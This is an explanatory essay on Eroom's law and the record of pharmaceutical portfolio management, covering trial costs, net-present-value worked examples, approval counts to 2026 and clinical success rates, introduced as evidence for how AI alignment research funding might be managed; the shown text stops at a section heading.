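# Eroom's law: falling drug research productivity, the record of portfolio management, and what both imply for AI alignment research

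## How drugs are developed and how companies choose between projects

Eroom's law is the observation that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled roughly every two years. Over those six decades, laboratory tools improved greatly and drug companies adopted formal methods for choosing which research projects to fund, yet output per dollar kept falling until around 2010. Some people now hope that similar management methods will speed up AI alignment research. The drug industry's record is relevant evidence, but it is hard to interpret because productivity might have fallen further without the methods.

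Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend, and how to check whether they do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* adds that these systems should avoid harmful side effects and remain under human oversight.

The institute, a government body, runs a grant fund called the Alignment Project to accelerate this work. Its staff assessed more than 800 applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, asked 101 applicants for full proposals, and funded 60, which the institute calls a portfolio. OpenAI used the same word in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, its announcement of a $7.5 million grant to the fund, and said that nobody yet knows which approaches will last as AI grows more capable. Krakovna (2017) had already argued in *Portfolio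 Approach to AI Safety Research* that research on the safety of future systems is so speculative that different teams should work under different assumptions, which makes it more likely that some of them will be right. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an index of current research programmes, starts from the premise that nobody can optimise the allocation of resources without knowing how they are currently allocated. Drug companies try both to spread their bets and to pick the best ones, which are different activities.

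### From target to approval

A drug project usually begins with a target, the molecule in the body, most often a protein, that the drug should act on. Suppose biologists suspect that blocking a certain enzyme would slow a kidney disease. Chemists look for compounds that block it, but the first ones they find, called hits, are seldom fit to be medicines. A hit may be too weak, dissolve poorly, or break down in the liver within minutes, so the chemists repeatedly make and test variants.

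Drug developers run the cheap tests first. *What Do Oral Drugs Really Look Like?* (Brown, 2025) describes a sequence that begins in test tubes and cell cultures, where a team measures how potent and soluble a compound is, how fast it breaks down and how well it crosses membranes. The team also checks for unwanted effects on other proteins, such as hERG, a channel in heart cells whose blockage can cause dangerous rhythms. If the compound passes, the team tests it in animals to learn how much of a swallowed dose reaches the blood, whether the compound helps in an animal version of the disease, and at what dose it starts to do harm. Many of these results feed into a "go/no-go" decision, and a bad result may end the project.

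Before any human takes the compound, the company must file an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, containing the animal data, the manufacturing details and the plan for the trial. The agency has 30 days to review it. Human trials then run in three phases, which the FDA's *Step 3* sets out:

- Phase I gives the drug to 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, for several months, to learn how much of it the body tolerates.
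- Phase II enrols up to several hundred patients who have the disease and lasts from several months to two years. It yields early evidence on efficacy and more on side effects, though these trials are too small to show whether the drug is beneficial.
- Phase III enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years, and its purpose is to demonstrate a benefit.

A Phase III trial needs more patients if the company expects the drug to have a small effect, because a small advantage over a placebo is hard to distinguish from chance variation between patients (Congressional Budget Office, *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry*). To sell the drug, the company then applies for approval, normally with data from two large controlled trials, though seven of the 59 drugs that the FDA approved in 2018 had skipped Phase III. One estimate cited by the budget office is that drugs spend an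 average of 31 months in development before human trials and 95 months in them, or about ten and a half years in total.

### Paying for failures

The budget office also gives average trial costs, in 2019 dollars, from a study of large companies' projects. Phase I cost $28m per drug, Phase II $65m and Phase III $282m, or about $375m for a drug that went through all three. The companies spent $1,065m on trials for every drug approved. The other $690m went on drugs that failed or that the companies dropped for other reasons.

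Of every 100 drugs that entered Phase I in that study, about 60 reached Phase II, just over 20 reached Phase III and about 12 were approved. The costs below assume that 21 reached Phase III.

| Stage | Drugs entering | Average cost per drug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 100 | $28m | $2,800m |
| Phase II | 60 | $65m | $3,900m |
| Phase III | 21 | $282m | $5,922m |
| All trials | | | $12,622m |

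Divided among twelve approvals, the total cost of $12,622m is about $1,050m each, close to the reported average. About nine of the drugs enter Phase III but never reach the market, and their Phase III trials alone add about $210m to the cost of each approval. A company that could identify those nine before Phase III would save a great deal of money. This is why the industry advises companies to "fail early", and it is most of the financial case for choosing projects well.

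Trials are only part of the expense. The same study put spending before human trials at $474m per approved drug, since companies make and test many compounds that never reach them. Investors also wait a decade or so for a return, and the profit they forgo elsewhere in that time is a cost too. With everything included, the estimates that the Congressional Budget Office compared range from $0.8 billion to $2.3 billion per new drug. The highest uses confidential data from ten large companies, which outsiders cannot check, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The importance of failure is much less in doubt, since recent estimates of the share of drugs that get from first human trial to market all fall between 10 and 14 percent.

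### Patents and generic drugs

A company recovers this money while nobody else may sell its drug. Most US patents last 20 years from the date of application, and drug companies often apply before human trials start, because information that comes out during the trials could otherwise invalidate the patent. A company that applies just before eight years of trials therefore has about twelve years of protected sales left, although US law allows up to five more to make up for some of the lost time.

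Once protection ends, other firms can sell generics, which are copies with the same active ingredient, strength and form. A generic's maker must show that the body absorbs it in the same way as the original, but can charge far less because it doesn't have to repeat the animal and human studies. According to the FDA's *Generic Drug Facts*, one generic competitor can lower the price by 30 percent, and five can lower it by nearly 85 percent. The original seller's revenue falls abruptly. Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor, which lost its patent in November 2011, had been bringing in about $11 billion a year, roughly a sixth of the company's 2010 revenue, according to *Portfolio Management in New Drug Development* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2014).

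A drug company must therefore keep finding replacements for products that are still selling well, and start work on them a decade before it needs them. Delay is also expensive, because each extra year in trials usually means one less year of protected sales.

### What a portfolio review does

Portfolio management is the process of comparing an organisation's research projects and deciding which to start, fund, delay or stop. In 2010, for example, the British drug company GlaxoSmithKline spent over $6 billion on research. Ding and colleagues counted 147 projects in 13 disease areas at the company that year: 34 in Phase I, 56 in Phase II, 36 in Phase III, and the rest awaiting approval or newly approved. In a portfolio review, managers periodically go through such a list and divide one budget among the projects.

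Company staff estimate each project's chance of passing each remaining phase, what each phase will cost, how long it will take, and how much the drug would sell. *Project portfolio planning in the pharmaceutical industry* (Wiklund, Ytterstad and Miller, 2025) describes a simple model that uses these estimates. It multiplies the cost of each phase by the probability that the project reaches it, so if a drug has a 60 percent chance of passing Phase I, the model counts 60 percent of its Phase II cost. It assumes that sales rise linearly to a peak, stay there until market exclusivity ends, and then drop to a fraction of the peak.

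The usual way to combine the estimates is expected net present value, which takes a project's forecast profits and costs, weights each by its probability, discounts it for time, and adds everything into one figure. *Assessing the Early Economic Feasibility of a Curative Gene Therapy*, a valuation of a possible treatment for multiple sclerosis, does the sum month by month:

rNPV = Σ CFₜ / (1 + r)^(t/12)

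Here CFₜ is the expected net cash flow in month t, adjusted for the chance of failure, and r is the yearly discount rate. The "r" in rNPV stands for "risk-adjusted". The therapy can fail at four points, and its overall chance of reaching the market is 10.1 percent.

In practice, managers consider the balance of the portfolio as well as how each project ranks on this figure. The method of Wiklund and colleagues lets a company require a minimum number of projects in each phase, so that its trial staff always have work, and in each disease area, so that a rival's breakthrough in one area does not ruin the whole company. Companies also plot projects on charts of risk against return. Some set aside separate budgets for particular kinds of project, which protects novel work that would not be funded on net present value alone.

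Large companies may decide which projects to stop using what Brown calls an attrition-based model, in which they advance the projects with the best technical, clinical and commercial prospects and slow or end the others. A company can therefore end a project that has nothing wrong with it because other projects look better.

### A worked example

A company is deciding whether to begin a Phase II trial. The trial costs $40m and succeeds with probability 0.3. Phase III would cost $200m and succeed with probability 0.6, and approval would be worth $2,000m in later profits. Leave discounting aside. If Phase II succeeds, the company will own a project worth −200 + 0.6 × 2,000 = $1,000m. It has a 0.3 chance of getting there, so the expected value today is

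−40 + 0.3 × (−200 + 0.6 × 2,000) = $260m.

The brackets are needed because the company pays for Phase III only if Phase II has gone well. If it had to commit to both trials at the start, the value would be −240 + 0.18 × 2,000 = $120m. The option to stop after Phase II adds the other $140m, more than half of the total. Companies therefore draw decision trees, which map each later choice and its possible outcomes, instead of relying on a single forecast of cash flows.

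If a sceptic on the committee puts the chance of success in Phase II at 0.15 and expects competition to limit the value of approval to $800m, the same formula gives $2m for the same compound.

| Chance of success in Phase II | Approval worth $2,000m | Approval worth $800m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | $260m | $44m |
| 0.15 | $110m | $2m |

Compared with another project whose expected value is $100m, this one ranks first if approval is worth $2,000m and second if approval is worth $800m. Under the table's most sceptical assumptions, lowering the Phase II probability from 0.15 to 0.14 turns a small gain into a small loss, and no committee can tell those two probabilities apart. Timing adds further error, because at a discount rate of 7 percent, $2,000m received in eight years is worth about $1,160m now.

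The ranking is only as good as the estimates behind it, and these are poorest early on. *Concept and application of the probability of pharmacological success*, a position paper on early decisions, points out that there is little or no direct evidence from patients at that stage. According to Brown, the attrition model assumes that early tests exist and predict what will happen in the clinic. He thinks this often holds, but finds chemical risks hard to judge at the start, and mentions the industry's many stories of chemists who persisted with a doubtful project and succeeded. Such stories make persistence look better than it is, because people are less likely to tell them about chemists who persisted and failed. Sales estimates can also be wrong. Pfizer was developing Viagra to lower blood pressure when a side effect revealed a much larger market.

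Even good data can lead to different decisions depending on how they are displayed. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment in which 34 faculty members at a Texas cancer centre had to decide whether to stop a clinical trial. The results justified stopping, but the doctors' decisions varied with whether they saw the same numbers as a table, a pie chart, a bar graph or icons. The formats they preferred did not produce the most correct answers.

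Bayney and Orellana (2026), in *Decision Analysis and Portfolio Management in the Biopharma Industry*, write that many portfolio decisions rest on data nobody can trace or defend, that companies fall back on single-point estimates when they are uncertain, and that they mistake ranking projects for selecting a portfolio. For example, a company with $100m to spend that ranks projects by value would choose one that costs $100m and is worth $260m over two that cost $50m and are worth $150m each, even though the two together are worth $300m. Bayney once led portfolio management for drug research at Johnson & Johnson and now runs a consultancy in the field, and the book recommends more rigorous portfolio management. Better optimisation would find the $300m pair, and a range in place of a single number would show the committee that its Phase II project may be worth anything from $2m to $260m. But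 the company would still need a test that predicts how the drug will do in patients to learn which end of that range is nearer the truth.

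## The industry-wide record of approvals, costs and returns since 1950

If drug companies had become much better at choosing projects, we would expect the industry's totals to show more approvals for the money, a lower cost per drug or higher returns for investors. In 2012, Jack Scannell, then an investment analyst, and three colleagues published the best-known record of those totals, which gave Eroom's law its name.

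### How the Eroom series works

Each point in the series is the number of drugs approved in a year divided by that year's research spending. The count includes new molecular entities and new biologics approved by the FDA. A new molecular entity is a drug whose active ingredient the agency has not approved before, and a biologic is a medicine made in living cells, such as an antibody. New doses and new uses of old drugs do not count. Scannell and colleagues took the spending figures from an annual member survey by PhRMA, the trade association of large US drug companies, and adjusted them for inflation.

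A quantity that halves every nine years falls by about 7.4 percent a year. Over 60 years it halves 60/9 = 6.67 times, a total fall of 2^6.67, or about 102-fold. The 2012 paper put the fall at around 80-fold, which takes log₂(80) = 6.32 halvings, or one every 9.5 years. Scannell's later essay for the OECD, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, puts it at roughly a hundredfold. The difference between 80-fold and 102-fold is about three years of decline at this rate, and the data are too rough to show which figure is right.

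Nearly all of the fall in efficiency comes from rising research spending. Approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year until around 2010, so spending must have grown about as much as efficiency fell. A hundredfold rise over 60 years is 8 percent a year above inflation.

Companies spend money on a drug years before it is approved, but the downward trend remained when Scannell and colleagues allowed for that delay in their 2012 paper. If spending grows by 8 percent a year and the lag is five years, each year's approvals are divided by a spending figure that is smaller by a factor of 1.08⁵, or about 1.47. Every point on the chart rises by 47 percent, and the rate of decline stays the same. A lag changes that rate only when the growth rate of spending changes. They also measured the decline over separate ten-year periods and found that no single bad decade accounts for the trend.

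The spending figures are incomplete because PhRMA surveys only its own members, while the approvals include drugs from every company. Since 2004 the whole industry has spent 30 to 40 percent more than PhRMA's members. Including the missing spending would make the decline steeper. If the 1950 figure is roughly complete, the fall would be 104- to 112-fold instead of 80-fold.

### Adjusting for wages and for lives saved

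The inflation adjustment is more open to question. General inflation measures the price of ordinary goods, but a research budget is spent largely on the time of scientists and doctors, whose pay tends to rise faster than prices. If their pay rose 1.5 percent a year faster, an hour of their work would cost 2.4 times as much in real terms after 60 years, and a hundredfold fall in drugs per dollar would be only a 41-fold fall in drugs per hour worked.

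In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues make an adjustment of this kind. They divide research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could hire, and call the output per researcher "research productivity". For new drugs, they found that research effort rose 9-fold between 1970 and 2014. Productivity fell 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered, for a 5-fold fall over the whole period. An 11-fold fall in 37 years is a halving every 10.7 years, a little slower than Eroom's law, as one would expect with this deflator. The two results are not fully independent because both use PhRMA's spending figures.

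"Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, but their work shows that research on computer chips has become less productive too. Keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chip makers still got exponential improvement from their growing effort, whereas drug companies got a small, steady number of new products.

Neither way of adjusting the spending measures how much the drugs help. Bloom and colleagues therefore measured output as the years of life gained when deaths from a disease decline, and divided it by the number of scientific publications on that disease. For cancer, each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985 and just over one in 2006. For heart disease, the same measure fell 25-fold between 1968 and 2011.

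These figures show that the decline is not just a result of counting drugs, but they depend heavily on how one measures effort. When the economists counted all publications on cancer instead of only trials, the fall between 1975 and 2006 shrank from 4.8-fold to 1.2-fold. Surgery, screening and changes in smoking also affect deaths, so the figures describe medicine as a whole better than drug companies.

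Other economists dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) presents the abstract of a study that followed US firms' patents over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input were rising. Such a rise in the drug industry would be compatible with Eroom's law, because companies often patent compounds before human trials and so could patent more compounds per unit of research while producing fewer medicines.

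### The break around 2010

The decline stopped around 2010. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel et al., 2020) documented the change, and Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020), on the venture capital podcast *Journal Club*, summarise its finding as a decade in which costs stabilised. Scannell describes an improvement that was modest compared with the earlier fall. He was more cautious in Lubroth's interview, *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, where he said that drugs per billion dollars had "bumped around flat" since 2010. Even flat efficiency is a large departure from the old trend. If efficiency had kept halving every nine years, by 2025 it would have been less than a third of its 2010 level.

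The recovery looks stronger in Bloom and colleagues' data. Productivity more than doubled between 2007 and 2014, from 11-fold below its starting level to 5-fold below. But this compares the lowest point in their series with one of the best years for approvals. The gap in the PhRMA survey may also exaggerate the increase. If companies outside the association paid for a growing share of research, the data would include their drugs but omit their spending.

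Scannell and his co-authors forecast in 2012 that the law would soon stop holding. Even someone who expected no improvement in science could make the same forecast. Spending that grows by 8 percent a year above inflation doubles every nine years, and investors will not pay for that indefinitely unless profits keep up. Once spending growth slows, drugs per dollar stop falling even if research works no better than before. Approvals also rose, roughly doubling since 2010, so if drugs per billion dollars have stayed flat, spending has roughly doubled too.

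Drawing on Ringel and colleagues, Scannell gives two connected reasons why approvals rose. Companies moved towards rare diseases, and genetic methods made it easier to match a disease mechanism with the patients who have it. When a fault in a single gene causes a disease, researchers can find the patients with a genetic test and make cells or animals with the same fault. A drug that works in those cells is more likely to work in patients than, say, a depression drug that worked in mice.

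This was partly an improvement in decisions, because a committee with such evidence will make fewer mistakes. But the improvement came from the evidence, and a committee that followed the same procedures with a poor animal model would have gained nothing. Scannell also finds that genetic methods have been much less useful for common diseases in which single genes play a smaller part.

Another possibility is that new biology took a long time to produce results. *The endless frontier?*, a 2020 paper on the recovery, mentions the hypothesis that the troubles of the early 2000s were a delay while drug research absorbed genomics and related fields. It also cites biological markers that help researchers match cancer treatments to patients. The timing gives this some support. A drug takes about ten and a half years to develop, so many of those approved between 2011 and 2015 entered development between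 2000 and 2005, when people in the industry were talking about a productivity crisis. A company's 2010 portfolio reforms could have influenced whether it continued with these drugs, but not its decision to start them.

### Approvals up to 2026

The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) shows how many novel drugs were approved in each of the last ten full years, and the FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists those approved since.

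| 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 9 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 46 | 59 | 48 | 53 | 50 | 37 | 54 | 50 | 46 | 46 |

The agency approved an average of about 47 drugs a year from 2016 to 2025. Its average since 2007 is 38, which implies about 29 a year from 2007 to 2015. By 9 October 2026 it had approved as many drugs as in all of 2025. At that pace, it would approve about 60 by the end of the year.

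Such projections are unreliable. Van Arnum (2026), in *Mid-Year Review*, counted 24 approvals by 7 July, against 19 by mid-2025. At that pace, the total for the year would have been 47, but the agency approved another 22 drugs in about three months, bringing the total to 46.

Much of the yearly variation in approvals is chance. In the simplest model, approvals arrive independently at a steady average rate, and the standard deviation of the yearly count is the square root of its average. For an average of 47 that is about 7, so roughly 19 years in 20 should fall between 33 and 61. Every year in the table is in that range except 2016, when the count was too low for chance of this kind to be a good explanation. The fall from 50 in 2024 to 46 in 2025 is too small to be evidence of a decline.

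The timing of approvals also adds some noise to the annual counts. BioCentury's *FDA approves seven NMEs in December* (2026) shows that seven of the 2025 approvals came in the last month of the year. If the FDA had taken a few weeks longer over each, 2025 would have finished with 39 approvals and 2026 would have gained seven, although the underlying research would have been the same. BioCentury also counts 55 approvals for 2023, while the FDA now counts 54. The agency sometimes changes a drug's classification after the year has ended.

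The doubling since 2010 is far too large to be chance, but a smaller improvement would be very hard to detect. Suppose better portfolio management raised the industry's output by 10 percent, from 47 drugs a year to just under 52, and nothing else changed. Distinguishing that from random variation at the usual two standard deviations would take about 18 years of data before the improvement and 18 years after it. Little in the drug industry, including its management methods, stays the same for that long.

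### What counts as one drug

The count gives every approval the same weight. The 2025 total includes both Forzinity, the first treatment for Barth syndrome, a rare disease of the heart and muscles, and Keytruda Qlex, a new injectable form of an existing cancer drug. The 2026 list includes a pill for obesity, which might suit many millions of people, and a contrast agent for MRI scans. The count omits vaccines and gene therapies because a different centre within the FDA reviews them. It therefore excludes the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which may well be the most valuable new medicines of the period. Including that centre's products raises the 2025 total from 46 to 58.

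As approvals rose after 2010, the number of patients eligible for each new drug fell, which Scannell attributes partly to the move towards rare diseases. In 2025, 23 of the 46 novel drugs had orphan designation, a status for treatments of diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. If approvals double while the average number of eligible patients per drug halves, the new drugs suit no more people in total than before. Patients with a rare disease often have no other treatment, so a drug for a few thousand of them can still do more good than a tenth drug for high blood pressure. The number of approvals therefore does not measure how much patients have benefited from the recovery since 2010.

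The standard for approval has also changed over longer periods. Scannell points out that an FDA approval today is not equivalent to one in the 1960s, although most productivity measures count them equally. Part of the industry's extra spending now buys better knowledge of whether its drugs work.

### Estimates of the cost per drug

The cost of a new drug is the inverse of the Eroom ratio, and researchers can check the industry-wide figure against estimates from individual projects. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, surveyed ten drug companies about 106 randomly selected drugs and included the cost of abandoned compounds. The average was $1,395m per approved drug in 2013 dollars, or $2,558m with a charge for the time that investors wait. The latter figure had risen by 8.5 percent a year above inflation since the previous study in their series.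 At that rate the cost doubles every eight and a half years, which is almost the same rate as in Scannell's industry totals.

The charge for waiting greatly affects the total. DiMasi and colleagues set it at 10.5 percent a year, at which a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.71. At 7 percent, it would count as $1.97. The campaign group Public Citizen objects that $1.2 billion of the total is forgone investment income, not money spent on developing drugs. The charge belongs in any calculation of whether research is profitable, but quoting the total as if companies had spent all of it is misleading.

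Wouters and colleagues made another estimate using only public information. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* (Jackson, Racz and colleagues, 2023) reports that Wouters's team found financial details for 63 of 355 drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018. Most of the 63 came from small and medium-sized companies. The median cost was $985m and the mean $1,336m, both including the cost of capital. The median was $766m for neurology drugs and $2,772m for drugs that treat cancer or act on the immune system. Jackson and colleagues suggest that DiMasi's figure is higher because large companies run more expensive trials and because his team assumed lower success rates.

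Each year, the accounting firm Deloitte estimates the cost of developing a drug at 20 large drug companies, based on their total research spending and the number of drugs they have in late-stage development. Its 2026 report, *Navigating the GLP-1 boom*, puts the cost at $2,671m for 2025, up from $2,229m in 2024.

| Estimate | Data | Cost per new drug |
|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues, without the cost of capital | 106 drugs from 10 companies | $1,395m |
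| DiMasi and colleagues, with the cost of capital | the same drugs | $2,558m |
| Wouters and colleagues, median | 63 drugs from 47 companies | $985m |
| Wouters and colleagues, mean | the same drugs | $1,336m |
| Deloitte, 2025 | 20 large companies | $2,671m |

Cost estimates vary even more across the wider literature. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*, a review, gives a range from $161 million to $4.54 billion. Because estimates differ so much, comparing one team's figure for 2003 with another's for 2018 can't show the trend, which only a team that repeats its own method can measure.

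Deloitte's estimate rose 20 percent in a single year, which shows how sensitive even a consistent method can be. Seventeen of the 20 companies increased their research spending, while the number of late-stage drugs fell by 4.6 percent. When a company stops a weak project, its past spending is divided among fewer late-stage drugs, so its cost per drug rises at first and a sensible decision can look like a loss of productivity.

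### How profits held up while efficiency fell

Drug companies were unusually profitable for most of this period, even though new drugs became a hundred times more expensive to develop. In the interview with Lubroth, Scannell said that returns on research were high and fairly stable from the 1960s until around 2000. At the rate of Eroom's law, the cost of a new drug rises about 22-fold in 40 years, so the profit from an average new drug had to grow by a similar factor for returns to stay level. Growing markets and higher prices made that possible.

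Research has taken up a growing share of the industry's income. In the early 1960s, according to Scannell, net income was about twice research spending. Now the industry spends more on research than it earns in net income. Around 2000, profits stopped growing fast enough to offset the rising costs, and returns began to fall.

Scannell measures this with return on equity, which is a year's net profit divided by the owners' capital tied up in the business. Ordinary accounts treat most research as a running cost, but he counts it as a long-term investment, like a factory, which adds to the capital on which the company must earn a return. On this measure the drug industry is now roughly as profitable as other industries. Return on equity has the great advantage of using actual profits instead of forecasts, but it reacts slowly. Profits in 2026 come largely from drugs that companies chose to develop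 ten or twenty years ago, so they are a poor guide to how well companies choose now.

Pauly and Myers (2016), in *A Ricardian-Demand Explanation for Changing Pharmaceutical R&D Productivity*, argue that the rising cost per drug was a response to demand. They build on the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo's argument that when the price of grain rises, farmers begin to plough poorer land, so the average harvest per acre falls although nobody farms any worse. Similarly, a drug company that expects higher profits per drug will take on projects that used to be too expensive. Pauly and Myers estimate that the industry has met demand consistently since the late 1980s and that the growth in research spending appears to have been profitable.

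Suppose a company can choose among four projects that will each produce one approved drug, at costs of $0.5, $1, $1.5 and $2 billion. If a drug is worth $1.2 billion, the company should fund the two cheapest. It spends $1.5 billion, gets 1.33 drugs per billion dollars and makes a profit of $0.9 billion. If a drug's value rises to $2.2 billion, all four projects are worth funding. The company now spends $5 billion and makes a profit of $3.8 billion. It gets only 0.8 drugs per billion dollars, 40 percent fewer than before, because it was right to fund the two more expensive projects as well.

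Portfolio management usually aims to maximise value. A company that ranks projects by expected net present value will fund an expensive project with a large market, which may lower its number of drugs per dollar. Eroom's law alone therefore does not prove that portfolio management failed to maximise value.

Demand cannot be the whole explanation, however. In the example the number of drugs doubles, but actual approvals stayed between 20 and 30 a year for decades while spending multiplied, so the cost of any given kind of project must have risen too. And if companies had only been taking up every profitable opportunity, it is hard to see why returns fell after 2000 to a level that Scannell thinks was probably below the cost of capital, which is what investors could expect to earn elsewhere at similar risk.

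Companies may have kept spending because a few of them were always doing very well. *Cancer medicines*, an article on the economics of cancer drugs, quotes Scannell's 2020 remark that the industry makes a disproportionate share of its profits from a few very big drugs. As long as some companies do very well, the others can tell their shareholders that they will too, even if the average company loses money on its research.

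### Forecast returns

Deloitte estimates the return each company can expect from its late-stage pipeline, which includes drugs in Phase III, drugs awaiting approval and some of the more advanced drugs in Phase II. It combines what the company has spent, including on failures, with sales forecasts adjusted for the chance that a drug fails. From these it calculates the internal rate of return, which is the annual interest rate that the expected profits represent on the money spent.

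The average return for 2025 was 7.0 percent, up from 5.9 percent in 2024 and the third rise in a row. Most of the improvement came from drugs that imitate the gut hormone GLP-1, some of which also act on a related hormone, GIP. These drugs treat diabetes and obesity, and account for 38 percent of the income Deloitte expects from the late-stage pipeline. Without them, the average return fell from 3.8 percent in 2024 to 2.9 percent in 2025.

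The median company had a forecast return of 4.0 percent. The average was higher than the upper quartile, so at least three companies in four were below average. A company that invests $100 and waits 12 years gets back $225 at 7.0 percent, $160 at 4.0 percent and $141 at 2.9 percent. It would need to get back $331 to cover the 10.5 percent cost of capital that DiMasi and colleagues used.

The 2.9 percent return shows that the recovery is narrow. It is arguably unfair as a measure of the industry's "true" return, because it excludes the best drugs, and an industry that depends on rare successes will always look poor without them. Backing an obesity drug early was an excellent decision, but one class of drugs is weak evidence that companies in general now choose better, particularly when the return on everything else fell.

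The forecasts may also prove wrong. Prices for obesity drugs could fall as more companies enter the market, or a side effect could emerge. Scannell also points out that companies become prominent partly through luck and then tend to fall back towards the average, so returns for a fixed group of prominent companies can decline even if the industry's do not. Deloitte selected its 20 companies by their research spending in 2020, having followed 12 when the series began. Its yearly figures are a reasonable guide to what analysts expect from large companies, but a weaker one to the productivity of drug research as a whole.

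### What the totals imply about portfolio management

None of these series has a comparison group, because every large company adopted some version of portfolio management while science, regulation and markets were also changing.

Even a large improvement in project choice could go unnoticed in the trend. Suppose that better choices gradually raised output per dollar by 50 percent over 20 years, which would be a great success for any management method, and that efficiency still halved every nine years, as Eroom's law says. Without the improvement, it would have halved about every seven years. Because approvals also move up and down by chance each year, nobody could tell from a chart of 1950 to 2010 whether management had slowed the decline in this way or had no effect.

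The record makes very large gains before 2010 unlikely. A method that tripled output per dollar would have offset about 14 years of decline, so the chart should have a long flat stretch unless something else got worse by the same amount at the same time. The chart does flatten after 2010, but this coincides with the move to rare diseases and the arrival of better genetic evidence. Separating the effect of decisions from these other changes requires data on individual projects and companies.

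## What databases of drug projects show about failure

Several commercial databases track individual drug projects. Their staff collect trial registrations, press releases and financial reports, and log each phase a drug enters. Most researchers who use these records define a project as one compound aimed at one disease, so a drug in trials for both asthma and eczema counts as two projects and may succeed in one and fail in the other. The attrition rate is the share of projects entering a phase that fail to reach the next one. If companies had learned to choose better projects, this rate should have fallen, unless something else pushed it up.

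### Why estimates of success differ

Missing records can halve the estimated share of drug projects that end in approval. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, analysed trials of more than 21,000 compounds between 2000 and 2015. They estimated that 13.8 percent of the projects that entered Phase I ended in approval using one method, and 6.9 percent using another method on the same data.

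Missing Phase II records can make the success rate look too low. Suppose 100 projects enter Phase I, 50 go on to Phase II, 20 to Phase III and 10 to approval, so the true success rate is 10 percent, but the database is missing the Phase II records for 10 of the 20 projects that reached Phase III. An analyst working phase by phase would find that 40 of 100 projects entered Phase II, 10 of those 40 entered Phase III, and 10 of the 20 in Phase III won approval. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 5 percent. Wong and colleagues got their higher figure by assuming that a project with records for Phases I and III must have passed Phase II, which in this example restores the 10 percent. No method can restore a project that left no record. Such projects are more likely to be failures, because companies have tended to report their successful trials, especially before a 2007 US law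 made registration compulsory.

The success rate also depends on what one counts. When Wong and colleagues counted only the main disease for each drug, the rate rose from 13.8 to 21.6 percent. Counting targets instead of compounds lowers the rate, because once one drug works, other companies develop more drugs against the same target. *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* puts the success rate before human trials at about 4 in 100 for compounds and perhaps 2 in 100 for targets.

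Sometimes nobody has recorded a project's outcome. *Systematic interrogation of diverse Omic data* used 107,120 drug-disease pairs from Pharmaprojects, one of the main databases, which gave each drug a single overall status. In 61,107 of the pairs, the drug had several possible uses, so the researchers had to work out from text notes which uses had failed.

Analysts also have to decide how long a project can go without news before they count it as failed. Wong and colleagues set the limit at 360 days after a Phase I trial, 540 days after Phase II and 900 days after Phase III. Near the end of the data, successes have already appeared but many failures have not yet reached the limit, so the latest success rates are too high. Changes to a database's records can also affect the totals. Citeline (2026), which owns Pharmaprojects, counted 22,940 drugs in development worldwide in early 2026, 3.9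 percent fewer than a year earlier. This was the first fall since the mid-1990s, but the company attributes it largely to a clean-up of its records.

### Success rates since the 1960s

The longest series comes from Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, who collected 60 estimates of clinical failure from 25 publications. Turned into success rates from Phase I to approval, their averages are:

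| 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3% | 19.2% | 20.5% | 11.9% | 9.3% | 9.2% |

These averages are rough. They give a survey of 58 compounds the same weight as a database of 21,143, many of the studies overlap, and sources disagree about similar periods. One put success at 11 percent for 1991 to 2000, and another put it at 19 percent for 1989 to 2002. Several members of the team belong to organisations that campaign against animal testing or develop alternatives to it, and they use the failure rate to argue for them.

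Studies that used one consistent method also found a decline after the 1990s. *Trends in clinical success rates*, by Smietana, Siatkowski and Møller, found that the success rate from Phase I to launch fell from 16.4 percent in 1996–1999 to 7.5 percent in 2008–2011. A 2010 study by DiMasi and three colleagues gave an earlier standard figure of 19 percent. That study covered 1,316 drugs from 50 companies between 1993 and 2009 and counted only each drug's main disease, so its figure is closer to Wong's 21.6 percent than to the 13.8 percent.

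Even taken at face value, the rise in failure explains little of Eroom's law. Drugs per dollar equal projects per dollar multiplied by the share of projects that succeed. Between the 1980s and the 2010s, the success rate fell by a factor of about 2.2, while Eroom's law implies a tenfold fall in drugs per dollar over thirty years. The success rate ended roughly where it had been in the 1960s, although drugs per dollar had fallen about thirtyfold by 2010. Most of the decline therefore came from spending more on each project that entered trials. Choosing projects better could have offset some of that, but a company with a 10 percent success rate would get at most ten times as many drugs from the same number of trials, even if it learned to pick only projects that would succeed.

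### The move to harder diseases

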